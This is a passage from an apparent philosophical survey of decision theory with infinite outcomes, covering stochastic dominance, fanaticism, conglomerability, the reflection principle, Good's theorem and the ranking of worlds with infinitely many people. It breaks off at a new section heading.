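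Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* illustrates the idea with a card drawn from a shuffled pack. Gamble 1 gives a scooter if the card is red, and gamble 2 gives one if it is a club. Neither statewise dominates the other. But gamble 1 statewise dominates a third gamble, which gives a scooter if the card is a diamond and so has the same probabilities as gamble 2. If gambles with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good, gamble 1 must be better than gamble 2.

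One gamble is usually said to stochastically dominate another if, for every outcome x, it is at least as likely as the other to yield something at least as good as x. This definition works when real numbers represent the outcomes, but can fail when some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose good coffee and a quiet room are incomparable, and having neither is terrible. One café offers both with probability 2/3 and neither with probability 1/3. Another offers both, only coffee or only quiet, each with probability 1/3. The first café dominates the second under this definition, but seems worse because it risks the terrible outcome. Russell fixes this by also comparing how likely each gamble is to yield something at least as good as some member of a set of outcomes. The first café is less likely to provide at least one of the two goods, so it no longer dominates.

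Goodsell's theory, DTU, combines stochastic dominance with the finite sure-thing principle and the requirement that any two gambles be comparable. It ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected utility. Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent with unbounded utility.

The countable sure-thing principle must be given up because of cases like the earlier tickets C and D, which depend on the same coin. They have the same probabilities of the same payoffs, so they are equally good by DTU. But if C pays 2ⁿ, D has an even chance of paying 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹, which average 2ⁿ + 1. So D is better given every possible result of C, and the countable principle implies that D is better overall.

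B is better than A in the original pair by stochastic dominance, but once the agent learns what B pays, A is better whatever the result. An agent who follows DTU can therefore still suffer losses like Lin's. DTU also leaves simpler questions open, such as whether the infinite gamble with an expected utility of 3 is exactly as good as a certain utility of 3. Goodsell thinks the most natural argument that they are equally good would rely on the countable principle.

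Russell uses "fanaticism" for what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and shows that two arguments in its favour are weaker than they look. The first, the argument about the distant galaxy, relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell adapts Seidenfeld and colleagues' proof to show that separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other if only the total number of happy lives matters. So a reckless agent who respects stochastic dominance must also sometimes let distant events affect a local choice. Separability for gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance and does support fanaticism, but Russell doubts there is a good reason to accept only this limited version.

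The second argument, from Hayden Wilkinson, uses the principle that if X is not better than Y whichever answer to a question is given, X is not better than Y now. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism. A fanatical agent can find outcomes that improve fast enough to build a gamble better than any of the gamble's own outcomes. Tickets A and B are then a counterexample to the principle, because B is better than A, but whatever the result of B, B is not better than A given that result.

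Weaker principles lead back towards fanaticism. Suppose that n happy lives have utility −1/2ⁿ, which lies between −1 and 0. Adding a known number of distant lives to every outcome multiplies all the expected utilities by the same positive factor, so it never changes how the agent ranks its options. But if unhappy lives count as negative values of n, ten of them have a utility of −1,024 and twenty have a utility of about −1 million. Utility then has an upper bound but no lower bound, so the agent will accept a serious loss to avoid a tiny risk of a sufficiently large one.

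Russell proves a general version of this result. Under further assumptions, including that a large enough gain in one place can always make up for a loss in another, the finite sure-thing principle and indifference to known distant lives together imply fanaticism about gains, losses or both. Russell is undecided about fanaticism and finds every consistent position strange.

Christian Tarsney defends an even weaker theory in which stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choices under risk. Neither the 100 certain years nor the long shot dominates the other, so this theory does not rank them, but it still ranks B above A.

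### Using infinite numbers

Ord compares the hyperreal values of gambles using the sequences that represent them. One value is larger than another if its sequence is larger from some point onwards. Sequences that keep overtaking each other need an additional rule.

For example, a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth ω is better than a St. Petersburg ticket. The sequence for the ticket is log₂ n, rounded down, and the sequence for the other gamble is n/1,000,000, which is larger whenever n exceeds 24 million. The same is true for any positive real probability of ω. Ord calls infinite values like the ticket's "lesser infinities". They violate continuity, because no gamble that gives ω with a real probability, and nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as the ticket.

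Under Ord's method of summation, doubling every prize may not double a gamble's value, a flaw he acknowledges. If the St. Petersburg prizes are doubled to 4, 8, 16 and so on, each contributes 2 to the expected value. But the running total up to n is 2 less than twice the original total, because each prize now enters the sum later.

He suggests adding up the outcomes by probability instead, from worst to best. Calculating the ticket's value this way means leaving out the best outcomes, whose combined probability is 1/n. When n is 2ᵐ, the first m prizes remain, and each contributes 1, so the total is m = log₂ n. Doubling the prizes now doubles the total. Adding 1 to every prize raises the total by 1 − 1/n, so B is worth 1 − 1/ω more than A.

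Ord avoids the conclusion that the ticket has no fair price only by rejecting the premise that no gamble is worth more than all of its outcomes. He considers keeping the premise by denying that any certain outcome has a lesser infinite value, but his theory gives such values to some endless lives. For example, a life with one unit of utility at times 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and none at other times, has a total utility of √ω, rounded down.

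Ord accepts that his theory is also reckless. He suspects the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that choosing the certain good could still be permissible even though taking the long shot might be better.

Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, instead keeps a countable version of the independence axiom. If preferences are also continuous, a bounded real-valued utility function must be able to represent them. Russell proves that, without continuity, an ordered and possibly infinite list of numbers between −1 and 1 can represent the value of each gamble. The first place where two lists differ determines which gamble is better, as with words in a dictionary.

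A simple case has three outcomes: nothing, a happy life and salvation. The agent chooses the gamble with the higher probability of salvation, and considers the probability of a happy life only to break ties. The agent then treats salvation as infinitely better than a happy life, and will give up a guaranteed happy life for any chance of salvation.

These lists allow infinite values but exclude a gamble that is better than each of its outcomes. Suppose G were such a gamble. Then G minus each outcome would be positive, and by countable independence, the average of these differences, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, would be positive too. But the weighted average of the outcomes is G itself, so the average difference is zero.

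Prizes in a St. Petersburg gamble therefore cannot keep doubling in value forever. If years of life are all goods of the same kind, their value is bounded, and the agent prefers 100 certain years to a longer life that is sufficiently unlikely. Tickets A and B then have fair prices, and the agent has no reason to reject B whatever prize B pays. Russell's agents avoid the St. Petersburg paradox, but they can still face Pascal's wager.

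## Conglomerability, reflection and the value of information

Bounded utility guarantees the countable sure-thing principle only if the agent's probabilities are countably additive. An agent whose probabilities are finitely but not countably additive can accept bets of a few dollars that together guarantee a loss. It can also know today whether its probability for some event will be higher or lower tomorrow, whatever it learns in between.

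A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A partition divides the possibilities into events, called cells, exactly one of which is true. An agent's credences are conglomerable if, for every claim and every partition, the agent's credence in the claim lies within the range of its credences in that claim conditional on each cell. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate a violation with someone who is confident that tomorrow will be sunny if it is cold, and confident that it will be sunny if it isn't cold, but thinks overall that it probably won't be sunny.

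With finitely many cells, this cannot happen to anyone who obeys the ordinary rules of probability. For a claim A and cells T₁ to Tₙ, each with positive probability:

P(A) = P(A and T₁) + … + P(A and Tₙ)

= P(T₁) × P(A given T₁) + … + P(Tₙ) × P(A given Tₙ).

The probabilities of the cells in a partition add up to 1, so P(A) is a weighted average of the probabilities of A conditional on each cell and cannot lie outside their range. If there are infinitely many cells, we need countable additivity to conclude that their probabilities add up to 1.

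### A fair lottery over the whole numbers

In a story by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, God has created infinitely many planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and is about to pick one. The Archangel Gabriel knows that God is fair, so he thinks every planet is equally likely to be picked. His credence in each planet is either 0 or an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. This is de Finetti's lottery, and Gabriel's credences are not countably additive.

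Suppose Gabriel has credence 1/2 that God will pick an odd-numbered planet, and the planets are sorted into the cells {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on. Cell n contains 2n − 1, 4n − 2 and 4n, so every planet belongs to exactly one cell. If Gabriel learns that the planet is 3, 6 or 8, he has no reason to favour any of the three, and his credence in an odd number falls to 1/3. The same is true of every other cell, so his credence of 1/2 is not an average of his credences conditional on the cells, which are all 1/3. Each cell contains two even numbers and one odd number. Finitely many planets, half of them even, could not all be sorted this way because the even numbers would run out first, but with infinitely many planets they never do.

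Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a definition that makes the example exact. The probability of X given Y is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of Y's members up to n that are also in X. The odd numbers then have probability 1/2 overall and exactly 1/3 within each cell. In a more extreme case from the notes, the square numbers have probability 0, because they make up 10 of the first 100 numbers, 100 of the first 10,000, and so on, yet some partition gives them a probability of at least 1/2 in every cell. One such partition pairs each square with a non-square: {1, 2}, {4, 3}, {9, 5}, {16, 6} and so on.

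According to Schervish and Seidenfeld, de Finetti was the first to notice such failures. They credit the mathematician Paul Lévy with an example that uses pairs of whole numbers, which can be drawn by two separate fair lotteries. If the first winning number is 1,000, only 1,000 of the infinitely many numbers in the second lottery are 1,000 or less, so the second number is almost certainly larger. The same is true for any other first number. But by the same reasoning, given any second number, the first is almost certainly larger. No credence that the second number is larger can fit both the partition by first number and the partition by second number. The same conflict arose in the game of naming the larger number, where the expected payoff depended on whose number was averaged over first.

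The credence of 1/2 in an odd number is open to challenge. Pruss (2022) argues that the numbering of the tickets is irrelevant in a truly fair lottery, so reshuffling the numbers should not change any probability. If so, the odd numbers cannot have a probability. If they had one, the even numbers would have the same one, so each set would have probability 1/2. But a reshuffling can also turn the odd numbers into 1, 5, 9, … or into 3, 7, 11, …, so each of these sets would have probability 1/2 too. Together they make up the odd numbers, which would then have probability 1 rather than 1/2.

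Pruss is drawn to a proposal by Peter van Inwagen that gives finite sets of tickets probability 0, sets that leave out only finitely many tickets probability 1, and all other sets no probability. This is little help to someone who must choose tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes a version by Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong in which participants choose, for example, between all the even tickets and all the multiples of three. The even tickets have the higher limiting frequency, 1/2 against 1/3, but van Inwagen's proposal gives neither set a probability.

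### Knowing in advance what one will believe

Suppose God will tell Gabriel tomorrow which cell contains the chosen planet. Gabriel updates by conditionalization, which means his new credence in a claim equals his old credence in it given what he has learned. So he can work out today that his credence that the planet's number is odd will be 1/3 tomorrow.

Gabriel can also choose what he will believe. As Arntzenius and colleagues point out, he could instead sort the planets into sets of five, each with one odd-numbered planet, and ask which set contains the chosen planet. Whatever the answer, his credence in an odd number would become 1/5. With sets of ten, each with nine odd-numbered planets, it would become 9/10. The same method can give him any credence that is a fraction between 0 and 1.

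He would have the same problem if he started from a credence other than 1/2. He could choose a question that would move him to 1/3 or one that would move him to 1/5, and his credence today can't equal both.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen formulated a principle that rules this out. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he states its general form, which requires a person's present opinion about an event to lie in the range of opinions that the person thinks they may hold at a given later time. He motivates it with a weather forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that there is a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster's manual implies that the 8 a.m. forecast will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. Something is wrong with the procedures, because the evening forecast is supposed to be the best available estimate of the morning one.

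For agents with exact credences, van Fraassen derives the more specific principle that one's present credence in A, given that one's future credence in A will be x, should be x. It follows that one's present credence in A should equal one's present expectation of one's future credence in A. This form is usually called the reflection principle.

Gabriel violates every version of reflection. His credence in an odd number is 1/2 today, but he is certain that it will be 1/3 tomorrow, so his expectation of tomorrow's credence is 1/3. He also violates the conditional version, because conditioning on something he is already certain of leaves his credence at 1/2.

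Van Fraassen argued that anyone who updates by conditionalization satisfies the general principle. The possible bodies of evidence form a partition, so the agent's present credence is an average of their possible future credences. This is the same argument as the finite proof of conglomerability, and it does not work for Gabriel's partition, which has infinitely many cells.

### Memory loss and expected irrationality

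Philosophers already knew of cases that seem to violate reflection. In William Talbott's example, a person is sure that they ate a croissant this morning but expects that in a year they will have forgotten and will think it unlikely that they ate one on this particular day. Van Fraassen replies that in a year the person should have a definite opinion only about how often they used to eat croissants, and a completely vague one about any given day. That vague opinion would not conflict with their present certainty.

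In other cases, people expect to become irrational. Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will make him think it wise to steer towards the rocks, and a drinker may foresee being too confident of driving home safely. Van Fraassen argues that either the later state is so disordered that it does not count as the person's own opinion, as with talking in one's sleep, or the person can resolve now to change their mind only for good reasons. Richard Jeffrey preferred to restrict the reflection principle to changes of mind that the person considers reasonable.

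None of this applies to Gabriel, who forgets nothing, stays sober, learns only truths, and updates in the way that was supposed to guarantee reflection. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne therefore find his case much more shocking. A different updating rule would not help him much. If he kept his credence that the number is odd at 1/2 after learning that the planet was 3, 6 or 8, he would have to think planet 3 twice as likely as planet 6, though he still believes that God was fair.

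### Good's theorem and paying not to learn

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the probability of rain is 0.6. Without a forecast, the best choice is to take it, for an expected utility of 5. With a perfectly reliable forecast, the walker takes the umbrella if rain is predicted, for a utility of 5, and otherwise leaves it, for a utility of 10. Waiting for the forecast therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, compared with 5 for deciding without it.

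The general proof has three steps:

1. Let A be the option with the highest expected utility now.
2. Given any answer the agent might receive, the option that is best given that answer is at least as good as A given that answer.
3. Average over the possible answers. On one side is the expected utility of deciding after learning, and on the other is the expected utility of A now. The first is at least as great as the second.

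The proof assumes that learning has no effects of its own, but looking up the end of a detective story before reading it may spoil the story. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. With infinitely many possible answers, the third step also needs a form of conglomerability, because it assumes that the current expected utility of A is an average of its expected utilities given each answer.

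Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld have shown that agents with merely finitely additive credences may pay not to learn something. Gabriel's lottery is a simple case. Suppose he may accept a bet that wins $6 if the planet's number is odd and loses $5 if it is even. His credence in an odd number is 1/2, so he expects to gain 50 cents. Whichever cell he learned first, his credence would fall to 1/3 and the bet's expected value to 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 5 = −$1.33, so he would refuse it and gain nothing. He knows this in advance, so he will pay up to 50 cents to decide before anyone tells him the cell.

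Lin paid $50 to avoid hearing what her ticket was worth because its possible prizes had no upper limit. Gabriel stands to win or lose only a few dollars, so bounding his utility would make no difference. Listening would not harm him if he could commit beforehand to accepting the bet whatever he heard.

The trouble also arises when every cell has positive probability. De Finetti attributed an example of this kind to the mathematician Lester Dubins. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If it lands tails, the machine picks a number by a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Gabriel hears the number but not how the coin landed.

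If the number is 5, Gabriel becomes certain of heads, because 5 had probability 1/32 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. Any other number would have the same effect. Before he hears the number, his credence in heads is 1/2, and every number has a positive probability (1/64 for 5). These probabilities add up to only 1/2, although some number is certain to come up.

A bet that wins $6 on tails and loses $5 on heads is therefore worth 50 cents to Gabriel now, but has negative value given any number he might hear. Because each number has positive probability, his preferences violate the countable sure-thing principle, even with small stakes.

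### Bets that guarantee a loss

In the story of the planets, Satan offers Gabriel a bet on each one. On bet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God chooses planet n, and otherwise receives 1/2ⁿ of a dollar. The chance of losing any particular bet is at most infinitesimal, so each looks favourable. If Gabriel accepts them all, he loses $2 on exactly one bet and wins less than $1 in total on the others.

This is an infinite Dutch book. As with McGee's bets, and for the same reasons, Arntzenius and colleagues do not regard it as evidence of irrationality. If Gabriel can decide about all the bets at once, they advise him to accept a finite number of them, the more the better.

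They also describe a loss that takes only two bets, one before the agent learns the cell and one after. In Gabriel's case, the amounts could be as follows.

| | Odd number | Even number | Expected value when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before learning the cell | +6 | −5 | +0.50 |
| Bet after learning the cell | −7 | +4 | +0.33 |
| Both bets | −1 | −1 | |

Gabriel can foresee the loss. He knows that he will accept the later bet, because by then his credence in an odd number will be 1/3. By his present credences, the later bet alone has an expected value of −$1.50, so he prefers to accept the earlier bet as well and lose $1 for certain. He would rather stop his later self from betting, but if he has no way to do that, he loses the dollar.

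### The dartboard

A countably additive probability function is conglomerable over every countable partition, because the finite proof then extends to countably many cells. But some partitions have uncountably many cells, such as the division of a square into its vertical lines.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe a square dartboard, based on a construction by Wacław Sierpiński, on which every point is black or white. Every vertical line is almost entirely black, meaning that its white points have a total length of 0, and every horizontal line is almost entirely white in the same sense.

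Hansel and Gretel, who share their winnings, are blindfolded while one of them throws a dart. Hansel then learns how much of the vertical line through the dart is white. He becomes almost certain that the dart hit a black point, so he accepts a bet that wins $1 on black and loses $2 on white. Gretel learns how much of the horizontal line through the dart is white, becomes almost certain that the dart hit a white point, and accepts a bet that wins $1 on white and loses $2 on black. Whatever colour the dart hit, one of them wins $1 and the other loses $2, so together they lose $1.

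The construction requires the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. The axiom of choice implies that any set can be ordered so that every nonempty part of it has a first member. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute this claim.

Together, the two assumptions let us put the numbers from 0 to 1 in an order where each comes after only countably many others. We colour the point (x, y) black if x comes before y in this order, and white otherwise. On the horizontal line at height y, the black points are those whose x comes before y. There are only countably many of these, so their total length is 0. On the vertical line at x, the white points are those whose y equals x or comes before it, so they are also countable and have total length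 0.

The black region has no well-defined area. If it had one, adding up the vertical lines would give the area of the whole board, and adding up the horizontal lines would give 0. One might therefore blame the paradox on the strange colouring.

However, the same problem arises with a plain rectangle. Suppose Gretel thinks the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the board, and a vertical strip covers 1% of it. The strip contains as many vertical lines as there are points outside it, since both sets are the same size as the set of real numbers. We can pair these lines one-to-one with the points outside the strip and make each pair a cell. The cells then cover the board without overlapping.

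Gretel's credence that the dart is in the strip is 1%. But whichever cell she learns it hit, she will then be almost certain that it landed on the cell's line rather than on its single point, and therefore that it is in the strip. Before learning the cell, she will accept a bet that pays her $2 if the dart is outside the strip and costs her $3 if it is inside. Afterward, she will accept a bet that pays her $2 if it is inside and costs her $3 if it is outside. Together the two bets lose her $1 wherever the dart landed.

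Her credences need not be perfectly even for this. The proof assumes only that, for any point and any vertical line, her credence that the dart hit the point, given that it hit the point or the line, is below 0.999. We can then choose a strip so that her credence that the dart hit it is below 0.001, but is above 0.001 given any cell. The matching requires neither the axiom of choice nor the continuum hypothesis.

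### What to give up

Countable additivity is defended on the grounds that it follows from continuity principles that seem natural, makes probability theory simpler, and protects agents from every loss that depends on a countable partition. But it forbids Gabriel from giving every planet the same credence. If his credences add up to 1, there must be some finite number N such that he is at least 99% sure that God will choose one of the first N planets, and nothing he knows about God's fairness supports this. Extending the requirement to uncountable sets would also rule out ordinary beliefs about the dartboard, because each point has probability 0 and so the whole board would have probability 0 too.

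Gretel's case therefore also requires her to have credences conditional on events of probability 0. Probability textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as P(A and B) divided by P(B), which is undefined when P(B) is 0. If Gretel has no credences conditional on such events, the cells cannot give her a conflicting set of credences, and she counts as conglomerable. But she may still learn which cell the dart hit, and she will then need some opinion about where it is. Arntzenius and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily say how she should form that opinion, and they find it implausible that any opinion would be acceptable. They accept that banning credences conditional on events of probability 0 and requiring countable additivity would together prevent the losses, but they think the ban's drawbacks are too great. The ban would not be enough by itself, because in Dubins's example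 every cell has positive probability.

Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of probability allows a compromise by defining conditional probabilities relative to a whole partition and requiring them to average to the original probability. If the matching of lines and points is regular enough for the theory to apply, Gretel's credence in the strip after learning the cell must average 1%. She would then typically have to think that the dart had hit the single point rather than the line. If she had learned the same fact, that the dart hit that line or that point, as the answer to a different question, she might have to think the opposite. The theory therefore preserves reflection, but it makes what she should believe depend on what else she could have been told.

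Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne accept the failures as rational. They acknowledge that violations of reflection are a drawback of their view, and count it as a benefit that decision theory can then apply to people like Gretel, whose uncertainty ranges over a continuous space. The agent makes only two decisions, so the loss from the two bets is hard to excuse by appealing to infinity. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne appeal instead to the agent's inability to bind their later self. Russell and Isaacs's objection to that defence in Lin's case applies here too, because the defence would equally excuse someone who violated the finite sure-thing principle.

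Gretel's case is stronger than Gabriel's. Gabriel's trouble comes from the fair lottery itself, since no starting credence in an odd number would fit all the questions he could ask. That is a reason to doubt that a rational agent could have his credences, and countable additivity excludes them. Gretel's credences are countably additive and as ordinary as beliefs about a continuous quantity can be. Anyone who wants to keep them must accept either some failures of reflection or Kolmogorov's dependence on the question.

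### Agreeing to disagree

Reflection concerns one agent at two times, and in 1976 Robert Aumann proved a related theorem about two agents. If the two start with the same probabilities, receive different information, and their resulting credences in some claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge when both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

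Aumann assumed that each agent's information forms a partition. This can fail if an agent does not notice that it has not been told something. For example, a guard who would hear an alarm if a thief came in may not infer from silence that there is no thief. The guard then knows that there is a thief when the alarm rings, but considers both situations possible when it is silent. These two sets of possibilities overlap, so they are not cells of a partition.

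Samet (1992), in *Agreeing to Disagree in Infinite Information Structures*, studies agents who know only truths and know what they know, but may be unaware of what they don't know. Aumann's theorem still holds for them if there are finitely many information sets (the sets of states that an agent may consider possible), or countably many, as long as no infinite sequence of them keeps shrinking. Samet constructs a counterexample in which that condition fails.

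Someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, and two agents consider whether it belongs to a set X. The set fills 1/2 − d of the interval, where d is a small positive number. Agent 2 learns nothing, so its credence that the number is in X stays at 1/2 − d. Agent 1's credence is 1/2 whatever the number is, and all this is common knowledge.

Samet's sketch of the construction begins by dividing the interval into thirds. If the number is in the left third, agent 1 learns only that it is in the left two thirds, and if it is in the right third, only that it is in the right two thirds. Let X fill slightly less than half of each outer third, and exceed half of the middle third by the same amount. These differences cancel in any two neighbouring thirds, so agent 1's credence in X is 1/2. But X fills less than half of the whole interval, because it falls short of half in two of the three parts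 and exceeds half in only one.

If the number is in the middle third, agent 1 needs different information, since X fills more than half of that third. Samet therefore divides the middle third in the same way, with shortfall and excess reversed, then divides the middle part of that third, and so on. In a finite structure, the process would have to stop, and agent 1's credence in X would differ from 1/2 when the number was in the last middle part, but the infinite structure has no last part. Because the parts shrink while d stays fixed, the full construction cuts successive middle parts into more and more pieces, which reduces the excess or shortfall that each piece has to contain.

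Agent 1 also violates reflection. It starts with credence 1/2 − d, like agent 2, and can be certain that its credence will rise to 1/2. This happens even though the probabilities are countably additive and every information set has positive probability, so the agents never condition on an event of probability 0. If agent 1 also drew conclusions from what it had not been told, its information would form a partition, and Samet notes that Aumann's theorem holds for both finite and infinite partitions.

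## Ranking worlds with infinitely many people

Infinity can cause problems for ranking outcomes even without uncertainty. Utilitarians rank outcomes with finitely many people by adding up everyone's welfare. If there are infinitely many people, the sum may be infinite or undefined, in which case utilitarians can't use it to rank outcomes.

Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, describes a choice between saving one person from a painful death and saving five others, when infinitely many other people will be fine either way.

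| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9, 10, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Save five | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both totals are infinite, so they give no reason to save the five, or even to save anyone, because the total would also be infinite if all six died. If infinitely many other people have lives with negative welfare, the total may have no definite value.

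We can do only a finite amount of good or harm, which leaves an infinite total unchanged. Theories that add up value therefore seem to imply that it doesn't matter whether we cause a holocaust or prevent one. Bostrom (2011) calls this problem infinitarian paralysis in *Infinite Ethics*. He thinks the world is probably infinite in the relevant way, and that even some credence in this is enough to cause the problem. Average utilitarianism is also affected, as are theories that weigh total welfare alongside special obligations.

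Someone can answer Pascal's wager by denying that they place infinite value on salvation. Bostrom points out that a similar answer is not available here, because anyone who thinks a world's value is the sum of the values of its parts must accept that some worlds have infinite value.

A natural fix is to add up the differences between two worlds, person by person, instead of finding each world's total separately. Compared with saving the one, saving the five is worse by 1 for one person, better by 1 for each of five people, and no different for anyone else, so the differences sum to 4. Under the general rule, which Wilkinson calls Additivity, the first of two worlds with the same people is at least as good as the second if the differences (first minus second) sum to zero or more, or to positive infinity, whatever order we add them in.

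Additivity follows from principles that are hard to reject. A world whose welfare levels are these differences has a total of 4, so it is better than a world where everyone is at 0. Adding the welfare levels in the "save one" row to both worlds gives the two original worlds, and this should not change the ranking. But Additivity does not rank two worlds when infinitely many people gain 1 and infinitely many others lose 1.

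### Pareto against anonymity

Suppose there is one person for every integer. Each person is either happy, with welfare 1, or not, with welfare 0. In world A, the happy people are those with even numbers. In world B, they are those whose numbers are multiples of four.

| Person | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
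| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By the Pareto principle, a world is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one. A is therefore better than B, because everyone who is happy in B is also happy in A, and people 2, 6, 10 and so on are happy only in A.

Anonymity is the principle that reshuffling who has which welfare level leaves a world exactly as good. We can turn A into B by such a reshuffle. First, we give person 2k's welfare to person 4k, so person 2's goes to person 4 and person 4's goes to person 8. Then we give the odd-numbered people's welfare, in order, to everyone who is left: person 1's goes to person 1, person 3's to person 2, person 5's to person 3, person 7's to person 5, and so on. The negative numbers follow the same pattern. Everyone passes on one welfare level and receives one, so by anonymity A and B are equally good, which contradicts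 the Pareto principle.

Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, credits the economist Peter Diamond with pointing out this conflict in 1965. Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero give an example in which everyone gains but the pattern of welfare stays the same. There is exactly one person at each whole-number welfare level, positive and negative. If everyone gains 1, there is still exactly one person at each level.

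The conflict cannot arise with finitely many people. Ranking worlds by total welfare then satisfies both principles, because a reshuffling never changes the total and a Pareto improvement always raises it. The reshuffling of A works because the even numbers can be matched one to one with the multiples of four, even though only some even numbers are multiples of four.

One response is to restrict anonymity to reshufflings of finitely many people, which can never turn A into B. This restricted principle, Finite Anonymity, is compatible with the Pareto principle. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman 2024) describes drawbacks of combining the two. If there are enough possible welfare levels, no assignment of real numbers to worlds can represent a ranking that satisfies both principles. Complete rankings that satisfy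 both exist, but nobody can explicitly describe one.

*Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity* instead keeps anonymity for all reshufflings, because when two policies lead to different numbers of people in each generation, there is no natural way to match the people in one future with those in the other. As a result, A counts as no better than B, although infinitely many people are happy only in A.

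### Reshuffling both worlds at once

Permutation invariance, a weaker form of impartiality than anonymity, requires that a comparison of two worlds stay the same if we reshuffle both in the same way. The reshuffling that turns A into B also turns B into a world where only the multiples of eight are happy. Since A is better than B, permutation invariance requires B to be better than this third world. The Pareto principle already implies this, so the two principles do not conflict here.

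Permutation invariance still excludes some popular rankings. Economists often use an overtaking rule, which puts people or generations in a fixed order and ranks one world above another if its running total is eventually always higher. Let C be the world where the odd-numbered people are happy. If we count outwards from person 0, C soon overtakes B, because odd numbers are about twice as common as multiples of four. Suppose we swap persons 1 and 0, persons 3 and 4, persons 5 and 8, and so on, so that every odd-numbered person changes places with someone whose number is a multiple of four. This turns C into B and B into C. By permutation invariance, B would then have to be better than C as well.

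The same three worlds show that permutation invariance and the Pareto principle rule out any complete ranking:

1. Swapping persons 0 and 1, persons 2 and 3, and so on turns A into C and C into A. If either were better than the other, the reverse would also be true, so neither is better.
2. If the ranking is complete, A and C must therefore be equally good. A is better than B by the Pareto principle, so C is better than B.
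3. Swapping the odd numbers with the multiples of four turns C into B and B into C, so B is also better than C, which is a contradiction.

Goodman and Lederman credit this result to the philosopher Amanda Askell. *Permutation-invariant social welfare orders are anonymous* (2025) proves more generally that every complete ranking satisfying permutation invariance also satisfies full anonymity. Anyone who wants permutation invariance and the Pareto principle must therefore accept that some worlds are incomparable.

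The remaining question is how many pairs of worlds a ranking can compare. The Pareto principle alone gives a ranking that satisfies permutation invariance, but this ranking doesn't put a world with a million happy people above a world where the only happy person is not one of them. Additivity supports many more comparisons. Goodman and Lederman study the ranking that makes exactly the comparisons Additivity supports, which they call the Sum Preorder. They prove that if there are only two welfare levels, it is the largest ranking that satisfies both the Pareto principle and permutation invariance, meaning that if any such ranking counts one world as at least as good as another, the Sum Preorder does too.

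Their main theorem allows any welfare levels, as long as each world contains only finitely many different ones. It needs a further axiom, Quasi-Independence. Under this axiom, if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so after we average both, person by person, with the same third world.

To see what the axiom adds, suppose the even-numbered people have welfare 2 and the odd-numbered people have 0 in world D, while the even-numbered people have 0 and the odd-numbered people have 1 in world E. If we switch from E to D, infinitely many people gain 2 and infinitely many others lose 1, so the Sum Preorder does not rank the two worlds. Perhaps D is better, since each gain is larger than each loss.

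But we can divide the population into four infinite groups. For each group, some reshuffling gives its members the welfare levels of the even-numbered people and gives everyone else the levels of the odd-numbered people. If D is at least as good as E, it remains so after each of the four reshufflings. Across the four versions of D, everyone gets 2 once and 0 three times, for an average of 0.5. Across the four versions of E, everyone gets 0 once and 1 three times, for an average of 0.75. By Quasi-Independence, 0.5 for everyone would have to be at least as good as 0.75 for everyone, which violates the Pareto principle. A similar argument with two groups shows that E cannot be at least as good as D either.

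Without Quasi-Independence, a ranking can satisfy the other two principles and still place D above E. The axiom is controversial because it rules out some egalitarian views. One derivation of it assumes that two lotteries are equally good whenever they give each person the same expected welfare.

The theorem also has a limit. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 1 in one world, and a different infinite group has welfare levels 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in another. Each group's total welfare is infinite, so the Sum Preorder cannot compare the worlds. Goodman and Lederman describe a ranking that satisfies all three axioms and places the first world higher. They leave open whether a largest ranking exists when worlds can contain infinitely many welfare levels.

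Within its limits, the theorem shows that any rule that fills the gaps in the ranking must give up one of the axioms. Some of these gaps are hard to accept. Suppose that in one universe 99% of the people on every planet are happy and 1% are miserable, and that in another universe each person's situation is reversed. Under these axioms, the two universes are incomparable.

### Totals that depend on an order

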